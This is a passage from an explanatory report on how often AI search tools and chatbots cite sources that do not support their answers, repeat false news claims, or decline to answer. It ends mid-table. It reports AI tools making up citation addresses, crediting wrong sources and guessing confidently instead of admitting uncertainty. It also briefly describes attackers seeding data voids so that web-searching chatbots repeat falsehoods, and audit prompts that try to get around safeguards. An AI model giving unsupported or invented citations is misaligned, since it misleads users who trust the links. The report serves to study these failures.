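Google's AI Overviews are probably the most widely seen cited answers. A version of Gemini writes them from web pages, and Google shows them above the ordinary search results to more than two billion users.

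### Are the claims in the linked pages?

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular searches from Google Trends between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A typical overview had eight links. The researchers checked the overviews in three steps:

1. *Splitting.* A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, broke each overview into claims that state one fact each and make sense on their own. A paragraph about the 2026 NFL draft became 13 claims, one of which was that the first round would start at 8 p.m. Eastern time on 23 April.
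2. *Downloading.* A program saved the full text of the linked pages, leaving out social media and video sites.
3. *Comparing.* Grok compared each claim with all the pages that its overview linked to and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page states it | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it loosely | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
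| Ambiguous | The pages disagree | The film *Good Grief* is from 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page mentions it | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | 7.0% |

The last three labels cover 11.0% of the 98,020 claims. "Omitted" means the linked pages leave out something the overview states, so an omitted claim may well be true. It may come from the model's training data or from a page that the overview doesn't link to. Xu and colleagues didn't check whether any of the claims were true.

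Some of the omissions come from the method. The researchers couldn't read the posts on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites that make up about 14% of the links. If those posts supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that link to them, the 11.0% rate would fall to 5.3%. Forecasts on weather pages had also often changed by the time the program saved the page. On the other hand, the "vague" label is lenient. The page cited for the Oscars claim, for example, gave that finishing time for the previous year's ceremony. Counting vague claims as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%.

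Grok seems to have been a fairly good checker. Two people reviewed 100 of its labels, 20 of each kind, and disagreed with only two, both of which were too lenient. The splitting step was weaker. It missed 273 facts in 100 overviews, about a sixth of the total, so nobody compared those facts with the sources.

The unsupported claims were concentrated in some overviews. 41.9% of overviews had no unsupported claims, while about 3% had support for fewer than half of their claims. An average overview contained 13 claims, and if 11% of claims were unsupported at random, only about 22% of overviews that long would have no unsupported claims. A reader therefore can't treat 11% as the risk in any particular overview.

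Google says it shows overviews only when it has high confidence in their quality, so in effect it silently declines to answer other searches. Xu and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often Google shows overviews on a topic and how well sources support the claims in them, though one might expect better support on topics with few overviews if the filter worked well. Health had the best support, at 94.8% of claims, and Google showed overviews for health searches about twice as often as average.

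### More accurate answers with weaker links

At the request of the New York Times, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested whether Google's AI overviews were correct and whether the linked sources supported them. It entered the questions from SimpleQA into Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the more complex overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The Times article, which the Miami Herald carried as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

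The two pairs of numbers come from different sets of answers. The article gives 4,326 searches as the study's basis, but *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) explains that the comparison of support covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi could collect usable overviews and links both times. The 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 answers, including the wrong ones.

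| 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the links support every claim | 52% | 38% |
| Right, but at least one claim lacks support | 37% | 56% |
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |

As a share of the correct answers, the rise is from about 42% to 60%, which is probably too large to be chance, even with only 158 questions. The gain in accuracy on these questions is only about eight answers, which could be chance, although accuracy also rose on the larger set.

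The larger set for Gemini 3 contains 1,609 overviews. About 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources. The overviews contain 4,876 separate claims, and 67% of those were supported.

Google's spokesman objected that SimpleQA contains errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". If about 3% of the test's answers are wrong, as one estimate suggests, they could account for up to a third of the errors Oumi counted in measuring accuracy. But the check on whether sources support the answers doesn't use the test's answer key, so errors in the key can't explain the poorly supported answers. Google prefers a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions, but Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points.

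The complaint about realism is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had failed, so answers to everyday searches should be more accurate. The newspaper's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour has the same weakness. It also seems to assume that every search produces an overview, but Xu and colleagues saw one in about 14% of their searches.

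Oumi used one AI model to judge whether the answers were right and another, its own HallOumi++, to judge whether the sources supported them. Staff checked HallOumi++ by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small and Oumi hasn't released the model for others to test.

A more serious problem is that many of Google's links point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi used HallOumi++ to compare the claims with only that passage and the page's title and address. A claim supported only by the next paragraph would therefore count as unsupported. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used other parts of the page, or pages that Google doesn't show. Xu and colleagues compared claims with whole pages, which must explain some of the gap between their 11% and Oumi's 33%.

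### How accuracy and support can move apart

An answer to a SimpleQA question counts as right if it gets one fact right, such as a year, but it counts as fully supported only if the links back every claim in it. Oumi's overviews contained about three claims each. A newer model may therefore score higher on accuracy but lower on support if it knows more and gives the right year from memory, then adds two details and links to pages that contain none of this.

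Length alone could greatly affect how often overviews are fully supported. Suppose each claim has an 80% chance of support, independently of the others. An overview with three claims is fully supported 51% of the time (0.8³), and one with four claims 41% (0.8⁴). One extra claim per overview would thus produce a drop almost as large as the one Oumi measured, even if each claim were as likely to be supported as before. Webb doesn't report whether the overviews got longer. He suggests instead that models that reason at length may invent more.

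"Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, asked in the newspaper. The counts for individual claims give some idea of how little a link can tell a reader:

- About 92% of the claims were in overviews that answered the question correctly.
- Among claims that the linked passage supported, it was 94%.
- Among claims that the linked passage did not support, it was 88%.

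So a reader who picks a claim at random and can't find it in the source should be only slightly more doubtful about the answer. Someone who checks the claim that answers the question would learn more, but Oumi doesn't give figures for that claim alone.

Readers can catch some errors by opening the cited sources, but not all. One overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organization's own list, which includes him. Another gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, but the linked Wikipedia page gives both years, and the other two links don't settle which is correct.

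Searching sometimes makes an answer worse, because a source can fully support a false claim. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post saying he had won a hot dog eating championship in South Dakota, which he had made up. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs and cited the championship. Google calls most examples of this kind unrealistic searches. That is a fair description of this one, but the same thing can happen on any subject that only one page covers.

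These results weaken but don't refute the claim that citations let users check answers. The linked pages contain most of what the overviews state on ordinary searches, but on obscure questions, where users have the most reason to check, more than half of the correct overviews included something the linked passages didn't support.

### Eight search tools and how often they declined

Google's overviews don't usually say "I don't know", so they provide little evidence of how many errors declining would have prevented. In February 2025, the Tow Center tested tools that can decline, for CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools passages from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

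The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles in 200 replies, but only 15 of the replies expressed doubt, and it never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered. Every other tool was more likely to give a wrong answer than to respond that it couldn't find the article.

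TechSpot gives a more detailed breakdown for these two, here converted to counts out of 200.

| Tool | Completely right | Partly right | Completely wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56 | 30 | 114 | 0 |
| Copilot | 16 | 14 | 66 | 104 |

Copilot was cautious about answering, but only 17% of the answers it did give were completely right, compared with 28% for ChatGPT, so it was not declining the hard questions and keeping the easy ones. It gave 40 fewer right answers than ChatGPT and 48 fewer completely wrong ones. If partly right answers do neither good nor harm, Copilot's caution is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than about 0.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. Copilot may have had a worse search system, though it was the only tool with a publicly known crawler that none of the publishers blocked.

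Some refusals had nothing to do with uncertainty. Gemini declined passages that seemed to be about politics, even from publishers that allowed Google's crawler. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more articles right than the free versions but also more wrong, mainly because they declined less often.

Many of the links could not be used to check the answers. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and it often made up the address even when it had identified the right article. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times.

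Tracing a quotation is an unusual task for a chatbot, and the researchers ran each query only once. All eight tools have also changed a great deal since early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. It matters more for this dispute that most of the tools guessed after a failed search, as Kalai and colleagues predict when tests give no credit for declining.

### Legal research tools

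Lawyers need both true answers and correct citations, and companies have marketed research tools to them as meeting that need. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its tool was designed either to answer from reliable data or "not to answer at all".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such promises with 202 legal questions, which they registered publicly before running the test. A law journal published the peer-reviewed version in 2025. They sorted the answers into three groups:

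- An *accurate* answer is correct and cites valid legal authority for its main points.
- An *incomplete* answer is either a refusal or a correct answer without citations.
- A *hallucinated* answer contains something false, or cites a source that doesn't support it.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
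| AI-Assisted Research (Westlaw) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without search. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's tool answered more questions than Ask Practical Law AI and made about twice as many errors. Between those two, Ask Practical Law AI, which often gave no full answer, is better for a lawyer if an error does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as an accurate answer does good, which is a low threshold in legal work. However, Lexis+ AI gave three times as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI with roughly the same error rate, so it was possible to keep errors that low without leaving so many questions unanswered.

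Ask Practical Law AI answered less often, but its answers were no more trustworthy. Excluding incomplete answers, about 46% were hallucinated, close to Westlaw's 44% and far above Lexis+ AI's 21%. Magesh and colleagues attribute its many incomplete answers to its library, because it searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, while the other two tools searched cases and statutes. Declining often for lack of sources doesn't necessarily mean a tool can detect bad answers, so this result is weak evidence against a well-chosen threshold for when to answer.

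Westlaw's error rate is partly due to the length of its answers, which were the longest, because a single false statement makes a whole answer count as hallucinated. Many of the errors were also hard to spot. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court decided. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real case by someone else. LexisNexis could still call that citation hallucination-free in the narrow sense that the case exists.

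Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from a case that a higher court had since overruled, without giving a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system wrote the sentence first and then suppressed links to cases that Westlaw marks as bad law. If so, this safeguard against citing bad law removed links from the claims that most needed checking.

The companies have updated these products since the tests in spring 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the figures for that reason, while UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17–33% as the rate for legal research systems. LLRX also reports that in April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The case shows that errors still reach courts, but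 a single case can't establish how often.

The nearest successor to the Stanford-led study is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four AI products scored within four points of each other. None of them seems to decline many questions. Alexi reports that its product answered 99% of the questions and that ChatGPT's non-response rate was four times higher, which makes it roughly 4%.

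But Vals AI's report can't show whether the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved, because it doesn't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. Companies with poor results have more reason to withdraw, so the published scores may overstate how well the industry's tools perform.

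### Why the error rates can't be compared

The rates in these studies range from under 10% to over 60%, but each study counts something different, so the rates don't show that Google's overviews are much more reliable than legal research tools.

| Study | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Popular searches | A claim that the linked pages don't support | 11.0% |
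| Xu and colleagues | Popular searches | An overview with at least one such claim | 58.1% |
| Webb | SimpleQA | An overview with the wrong answer | 9% |
| Webb | SimpleQA | A claim that the linked passages don't support | 33% |
| Webb | SimpleQA | An overview that is wrong or has an unsupported claim | 61% |
| CJR | Passages from news articles | A reply that misidentifies the article or its source | Over 60% |
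| Magesh and colleagues | Legal research | An answer with any false statement or false citation | 17–33% |

Xu's two rates describe the same overviews, and so do Webb's three. Xu's rate is 11% when counting claims and 58% when counting whole answers, so Google's critics and defenders can each quote a figure that suits them.

The rates depend as much on the questions asked as on the counting method. More than half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport, where many recent pages give the same score or date. Magesh and colleagues included questions on which courts disagree and questions with a false premise. The rates also treat refusals differently. The legal rates are shares of all 202 questions, so a tool can lower its rate by declining to answer, as Ask Practical Law AI did. Google's rates exclude searches for which it showed no overview.

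Error rates are safer to compare within one study, where the questions and rules stay the same. Even then, an error rate alone doesn't show whether people would be better off with a refusal. The Decoder notes that Oumi didn't test whether users would have found better answers in the ordinary search results. Vals AI did include a comparison with lawyers, and Alexi reports that its own product was accurate on 80% of the questions and the lawyers on 71%. Lawyers who get no answer from the software and do the research by hand will also make mistakes.

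## What happens on news questions, where sources are false or missing?

On news questions, the leading chatbots replaced refusals with search within about a year. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites and sells the ratings, tested ten of them on false claims during that time. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that they declined to answer 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025, while the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff" and argues that chatbots with web search stopped citing their knowledge cut-off dates and began to repeat what they found online, including Russian propaganda.

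### How the audits work

Each audit uses ten false claims that are spreading online, about politics, health, international affairs or companies. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, its analysts put each claim to each chatbot in three ways:

- An "innocent user" asks neutrally about the claim.
- A "leading prompt" assumes that the claim is true and asks for more details.
- A "malign actor" tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

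The ten chatbots give 300 replies in total. The analysts classify each reply as a debunk if it refutes the claim, as misinformation if it repeats the claim, even with a warning, or as a non-response, such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment".

A Russian influence operation spread a false story that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The story appeared on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that when the ten chatbots were asked about the claim in August 2025, six repeated it as fact.

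### What replaced the refusals

The headline figures leave out how often the chatbots debunked false claims. NewsGuard (2025) reported in its press release that the chatbots answered every prompt in August 2025 and got 35% wrong. They must therefore have debunked the false claims in the other 65%, up from 51% in its August 2024 audit.

| Reply | August 2024 | August 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
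| Debunks the claim | 51% | 65% | +14 |
| Repeats the claim | 18% | 35% | +17 |
| Declines | 31% | 0% | −31 |

The 31-point drop in refusals became a 14-point rise in debunks and a 17-point rise in falsehoods. If a debunk scores 1, a refusal 0 and a falsehood −λ, the net change is 14 − 17λ, which is positive only if λ is below about 0.8. Most people would put the harm of a false story about a war or a vaccine higher than that. The case for answering is stronger if refusals also count as harmful. If each refusal scores −0.5, the net change is positive for λ up to about 1.7.

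NewsGuard used to judge refusals much more harshly. Its earlier *Monthly AI Misinformation Monitor* page described avoiding the question as "settling for an incomplete product", and its "fail rate" counted a non-response and a falsehood as equally bad. By that measure the chatbots improved, with the rate falling from 49% to 35%. The press release mentions this, but attributes the improvement entirely to the refusals that had counted as failures the year before. NewsGuard still says that refusing "left users in the dark", while Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* quotes it as saying that "eschewing caution has had a real cost". Both can be true, but whether things got better overall depends on λ, and NewsGuard doesn't propose a value.

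### Did losing the refusals cause the rise?

Some of the new falsehoods can't have replaced refusals. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, so it had no refusals to replace, yet a year later it repeated false claims 47% of the time. Among the other nine chatbots, about 56 more debunks and 37 more falsehoods replaced the lost refusals. Excluding Perplexity raises the break-even λ from 0.8 to 1.5.

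The choice of month matters even more. The table gives the results of eleven audits, rounded to whole numbers.

| Audit | Repeats the claim | Declines | Debunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% |
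| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

From July 2024 to July 2025, refusals fell from 29% to 5% and falsehoods fell from 30% to 20%, so comparing those two months would have supported the opposite headline. The highest rate of falsehoods in the table is from December 2024, when the chatbots still declined more than a fifth of the prompts. Between July and August 2025, falsehoods rose by 15 points, although refusals could have fallen by at most 5 points.

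Averaging the months gives a steadier picture. Between the six audits from 2024 and the five from 2025, refusals fell from 23.6% to 8.1%, debunks rose from 50.1% to 63.4%, and falsehoods rose from 26.3% to 28.5%. By these figures, the change does more good than harm unless a falsehood does more than about six times as much harm as a debunk does good. This probably overstates the benefit of search, because the models themselves improved over the period (OpenAI's entry went from ChatGPT-4 to ChatGPT-5) and would have debunked more claims anyway.

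The results vary a lot from month to month because each audit uses only ten claims, and the claims are new each time. All the chatbots get the same ten, so a single convincing hoax can move the overall result by up to ten percentage points.

The prompts are another difficulty. A third of them come from the "malign actor", and a refusal there may be a safety refusal, unrelated to uncertainty. In 2024, the American broadcaster VOA reported that about 70% of the repeated falsehoods came in reply to such prompts. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends them on the grounds that propagandists do use chatbots this way. That's reasonable for an audit of misuse, but someone who wants to know whether a story is true needs the rate for ordinary users' prompts. In a later NewsGuard audit, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated ten pro-China falsehoods 24%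 of the time in reply to typical users' prompts in English.

A more basic problem is that the audits test only false claims, so a high score doesn't show whether a chatbot checks the evidence or just denies whatever sounds unlikely. A chatbot that replied "That didn't happen" to everything would get a perfect score. ChatGPT gave that reply, wrongly, when Wired asked about Maduro's capture.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the 35% figure, because it uses the figure to advertise its own news chatbot, which draws only on sites the company rates as reliable. The figure is an average across ten chatbots in one month. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), the rate was just over 28%.

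The audits are good evidence that chatbots with search often repeat false claims on contested subjects, but weak evidence that this got much worse because chatbots stopped declining to answer.

### Chatbots against search engines

NewsGuard's audits also don't show what users would have found if the chatbot had declined. In August 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, from the American public broadcaster NPR, reported on an experiment that made this comparison. NPR and NewsGuard used 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to the six chatbots that Americans use most, all of which could search the web.

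The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. A reply counted as a debunk only if it opened with a direct and accurate answer, analysed the claim or its sources correctly, and reached the right conclusion. For example, all six chatbots rejected the premise of the question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Russia had shelled the monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets had blamed Ukraine.

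NPR then compared how often each tool failed to challenge a false story at all. A search engine failed only if every relevant result on its first page repeated the story uncritically. This test was lenient toward search engines, since a user might not open the one result that challenged the story. The chatbots still failed less often.

This is some of the best evidence available that refusing to answer questions like these can do harm. If the user then runs an ordinary search, they are less likely to find anything that contradicts the false story than if the chatbot had answered.

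But search and citation alone are not enough. The AI summaries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo also draw on web results, and together they failed to challenge the false stories more often than the plain search results did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's debunked fewer than half. Microsoft replied that it encourages users to check sources. Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context and links.

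The NPR test only partly answers the 2025 finding. NPR didn't use hostile prompts or test Inflection's Pi and Perplexity, which had the two worst scores in August 2025. Some of the stories were seven months old, so fact-checkers had had time to respond to them. Even with those advantages, the chatbots debunked about the same share as in NewsGuard's July 2025 audit, so the result isn't clear evidence that they had improved. NPR also didn't test a chatbot that declines when its evidence is poor, which would be the fairest comparison for one that always answers.

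A reply from Meta AI shows why a hedge may not be a good substitute for a refusal. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The caveat that it couldn't find official confirmation came in the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but do little good after a long list of falsehoods.

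### How good are the sources?

Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, published a harsher assessment in May 2026, based on more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. On foreign policy, 35% of answers cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times.

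Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from foreign affairs experts. Without published checks of that model against human graders, the 36% is hard to rely on. The 90% is even less informative because it combines factual errors with judgements about bias. Citing a state outlet isn't necessarily a mistake, since an answer may cite RT to report what the Russian government claims. In NPR's test, chatbots cited state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them.

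*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) used a more transparent method. The researchers took 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters, and asked four assistants about each claim in six ways. Half the prompts were phrased as if from a user who wanted to check the claim, and half as if from one who believed it. The researchers looked up the cited sites in a public database of media ratings and had a language model judge whether the cited pages supported each factual statement in the answers.

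| Assistant | Sources per answer | Low-credibility sources | Answers citing a disinformation site | Statements that cited pages support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 2.3% | 14% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2.0% | 15% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 1.1% | 4% | 74% |

Few cited sources are bad, but an answer with 20 sources has many chances to include one. This helps explain how one study can find that assistants mostly cite respectable sites while another finds questionable ones in a third of answers. Only 20 of about 2,400 replies were refusals, all from Qwen Chat.

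The user's attitude to the claim made little difference. When the user believed it, the share of low-credibility sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7% for GPT-4o and didn't rise for Perplexity. The subject mattered more. Credible pages supported 82% of GPT-5's statements about health but only 64% of those about local matters. For Qwen Chat, the figure fell from 81% to 53%.

Vykopal and colleagues didn't score whether the assistants reached the right verdict, so their results can't confirm or refute NewsGuard's. They mostly used long-standing claims that fact-checkers had already reviewed. About 89% of the answers from the two OpenAI models cited at least one fact-checking site, which wouldn't be possible for a story published the same day.

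Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a September 2026 NewsGuard audit in which 48.2% of 168 chatbot answers about elections cited a partisan site made to look like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The 48.2% figure doesn't measure how many answers were wrong, but a reader who judged the site by its newspaper-like name would have trusted it too much.

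### When the false pages come first

Chatbots do well on events that reporters have covered thoroughly. Lawfare notes that when NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. Chatbots do worse on what Microsoft researchers call data voids, topics with little reliable information available.

The pages that spread a new hoax appear before any page that debunks it. Nobody writes a page explaining that Igor Grosu did not insult Moldovans until someone has claimed that he did and someone else has looked into it. Until then, a search engine that ranks pages by how well they match the question will return the hoax, often in several copies, because those pages contain the same names and phrases as the question. Checking for sufficient context will not expose the hoax, and neither will comparing the copies. NewsGuard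 observed in July 2025 that chatbots seemed to treat the repetition of a claim as a sign that it was reliable.

People disagree about whether propagandists succeed by flooding the web or by benefiting from these gaps. NewsGuard emphasizes volume, counting 3.6 million articles from the Pravda network in 2024 that spread just 207 false claims. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research that blames the gaps, and describes how an attacker could exploit them by finding a topic with few good pages and publishing false ones. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media, warns of the same tactic. If the gaps matter most, a few pages may be enough, and blocking the largest propaganda networks won't solve the problem. Blocking is also difficult. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped citing the Pravda sites in March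 2025, it began citing the network's posts on a Russian social media platform.

Restricting a model to reputable sites wouldn't always help either. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, social media users posted a flight-tracking screenshot that seemed to show a Chinese cargo plane over Iran, supposedly carrying military aid. The flights belonged to Cargolux, an airline based in Luxembourg, and none had entered Iranian airspace. Six days after the claim appeared, six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact, according to Talbot and Olson (2025) in *AI False Claims Monitor*. The *Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had also repeated it. NewsGuard scores their reliability at 75 and 100 out of 100, both above the minimum of 60 for sources used by its own chatbot. Cargolux had posted a denial on its website, which a model could have found by looking for a statement from the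 company.

A void can exist in one language but not another. The chatbots that Lin and Blachez tested repeated the pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin (33% of the time) than in English (24%) because state-sponsored content dominates the Mandarin pages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) found a milder case in Hindi. Suzgun and Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC reports published the same day. Accuracy averaged 79% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and 89–91% on those from each of the other five language services. When the chatbots couldn't find the Hindi article, they often answered from an English page on the same subject. For example, a BBC Hindi report put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but one model found an English page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

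### Would it help to wait, or to decline?

Waiting often helps. NewsGuard warns that anyone who repeats its audits weeks later will get different results, partly because fact-checks have appeared in the meantime. Falsehoods fell from 28% to 20% between June and July 2025, which NewsGuard attributes to a quieter month for breaking news, though that is an interpretation of two small samples.

The most direct evidence comes from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026), which asked chatbots about false stories before and after publishing articles on them. It found 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots corrected their answers within days and cited the article, while others kept giving the wrong answer. Full Fact doesn't give a rate of correction, but its results show that chatbots can fail to find or rely on an accurate page.

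A model that receives a good page usually gets the answer right. In *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, researchers gave models summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best score rose from 0.27 without the summaries to 0.90 with them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Models therefore fail on questions with false or missing sources mainly because they lack good evidence, and more reasoning about the same pages is unlikely to help.

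A chatbot can't postpone its reply for a week, so in practice waiting means declining now and letting the user ask again. Declining every question about recent events would be wasteful. The best model in Suzgun and Zou's test, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% of the same-day questions right, so declining them all would lose about 22 right answers for each error prevented. Accuracy was 16–17 points lower when models had to write their own answers, but declining would still lose nearly four right answers per error prevented.

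The case for declining is stronger when the question itself may contain a false detail. When Suzgun and Zou altered one detail in some of their questions, such as who had said something, the accuracy of four of the stronger models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, with GPT-5 lowest and Grok 4 highest. A model could notice the false detail and still answer incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the correct final answer only 55% of the time.

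So a model needs to recognize which stories it has poor evidence for. Some usable signs are a claim that is only days old, pages that all trace back to one post or screenshot, and no statement from the people or companies involved. When a model sees these signs, it can do better than a bare refusal. In the cargo plane case, it could have replied, "Several newspapers report this based on a flight-tracking screenshot. The airline denies it, and I found no independent confirmation." ChatGPT did something similar in NPR's test when it pointed out that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media.

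NewsGuard's scoring doesn't reward this kind of caution. It counts an honest "it's too early to tell" as a non-response, and may count a careful account of an unconfirmed report as misinformation with a caveat. A better test would mix true and false stories, put the same questions to chatbots on the first day, after a few days and after a month, and record refusals separately. It would show whether chatbots hold back when the evidence is weak and answer once it improves.

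## Do readers use citations to catch errors?

People who want models to cite instead of decline often argue that a wrong answer does less harm with a source than without one, because readers can check the link. This works only if readers open the page and can tell from it that the answer is wrong.

### How often people open the links

The best data on ordinary behaviour come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). In March 2025, 900 American adults let Pew record their browsing. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to those results pages.

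The figure is imprecise because Pew missed clicks on any links after the first three in each summary and re-ran the searches in April, by which time some summaries may have changed. Many searches also don't need checking. Still, if people are no more likely to click when a summary is wrong, readers would use the links to catch at most about one error in a hundred.

Readers could also check a summary by opening an ordinary search result, but they clicked one on only 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% of visits without one. They were also more likely to stop browsing when there was a summary (26% against 16%). The two groups of searches aren't quite alike, because Google shows summaries mostly for questions and long queries.

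People describe themselves as more careful than Pew's data suggests. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI at least once a month, and 94.7% said they verify chatbots' answers some of the time. Only 39 people said they never do, and 14 said they always do. The most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. The survey and Pew's data can both be right, since someone who opens one link a month verifies answers "some of the time". About 39% said they double-check when the subject is important, so people may be more likely to check answers where an error would do the most harm.

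In experiments, people check citations more often than Pew's users did, but they still usually don't check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every assistant. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had people answer difficult questions with an AI's help, first in a think-aloud study with 16 participants and then in an online experiment with 308.

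| Task | What counts as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|
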